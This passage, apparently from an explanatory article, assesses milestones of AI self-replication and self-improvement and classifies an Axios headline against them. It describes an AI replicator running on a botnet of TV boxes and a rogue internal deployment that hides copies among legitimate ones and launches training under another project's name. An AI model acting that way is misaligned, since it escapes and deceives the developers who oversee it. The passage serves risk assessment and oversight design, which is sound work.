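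Hardware makes this combination unlikely on household devices for now. Suppose a replicator controlled two million TV boxes, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet, and each group of 15 ran one copy at 0.39 tokens per second, as in Anthropic's experiment. The whole network would process about 52,000 tokens per second. Reading 18 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Qwen2.5-72B, would take 11 years. Training needs roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so training on that many tokens would take over 30 years even if slow home connections caused no delay. The copies could still improve their harness or leave each other better notes, which needs far less hardware.

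A developer's own data centre is a more plausible place for it, because the weights, processors and training software are already there. Anthropic's February report lists a "persistent rogue internal deployment" as one of eight dangers, separate from escape to the outside. Such a model could hide copies among thousands of legitimate ones and start a training run under another project's name. The European code covers part of this by counting models among possible insider threats and calling for developers to keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights. A register of training runs, each with a named person who approved it, would serve the same purpose for the improvement list.

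The order in which a system reaches the milestones also affects what a pause could achieve. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A pause would stop companies from training successors, but it would not stop copies already running on other people's machines.

A system that passes a milestone may never use the ability it has shown. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the standard assumption that an AI capable of improving itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib warns that focusing on unimportant paths to danger could make people overlook the important ones. Löb's theorem gives one reason to take his doubt seriously, since a system that can't prove its successor trustworthy might hesitate to build one. But such reluctance offers little protection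 when people want the improvement. OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, and such a system would need only an instruction to start work on improving itself.

### A headline placed in the table

On 4 June 2026 Axios published an article headlined *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Its first sentence makes the stronger claim that AI will soon be able to advance itself "without human involvement", so the two claims belong in different rows.

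1. Decide which list applies. A successor is a different model, and the article doesn't describe any weights moving to another machine. The claim is about improvement, so none of the reproduction rows is relevant.

2. Find the evidence. The article relies on *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent. The company also reported large gains in research and debugging.

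3. Compare the evidence with the tests. A share of code passes no row, because it doesn't show what the code changed. The table lists it as a false positive for the second improvement row, along with speed-ups of small test programs such as Anthropic's 52-fold result.

4. Check what people supplied. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, an article about the same publication, notes that humans still drive model development. The third improvement row is therefore not passed.

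5. Separate the present from the forecast. "Without human involvement" describes the third improvement row, and the article expects it "soon". Anthropic's own wording is more careful, since it calls the outcome "not inevitable". Jack Clark's estimate for the end of 2028, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported a month earlier, is a forecast about the same row.

The headline's cautious claim, that AI could soon "help" build its successors, belongs in the second improvement row and was already out of date, because AlphaEvolve had helped train later Gemini models in 2025. The first sentence belongs in the third row as a forecast. For that forecast to be met, a developer would need records showing that no person made a decision between the start of the project and the final tests, and outside testers would have to find the new model at least as good as the old one.
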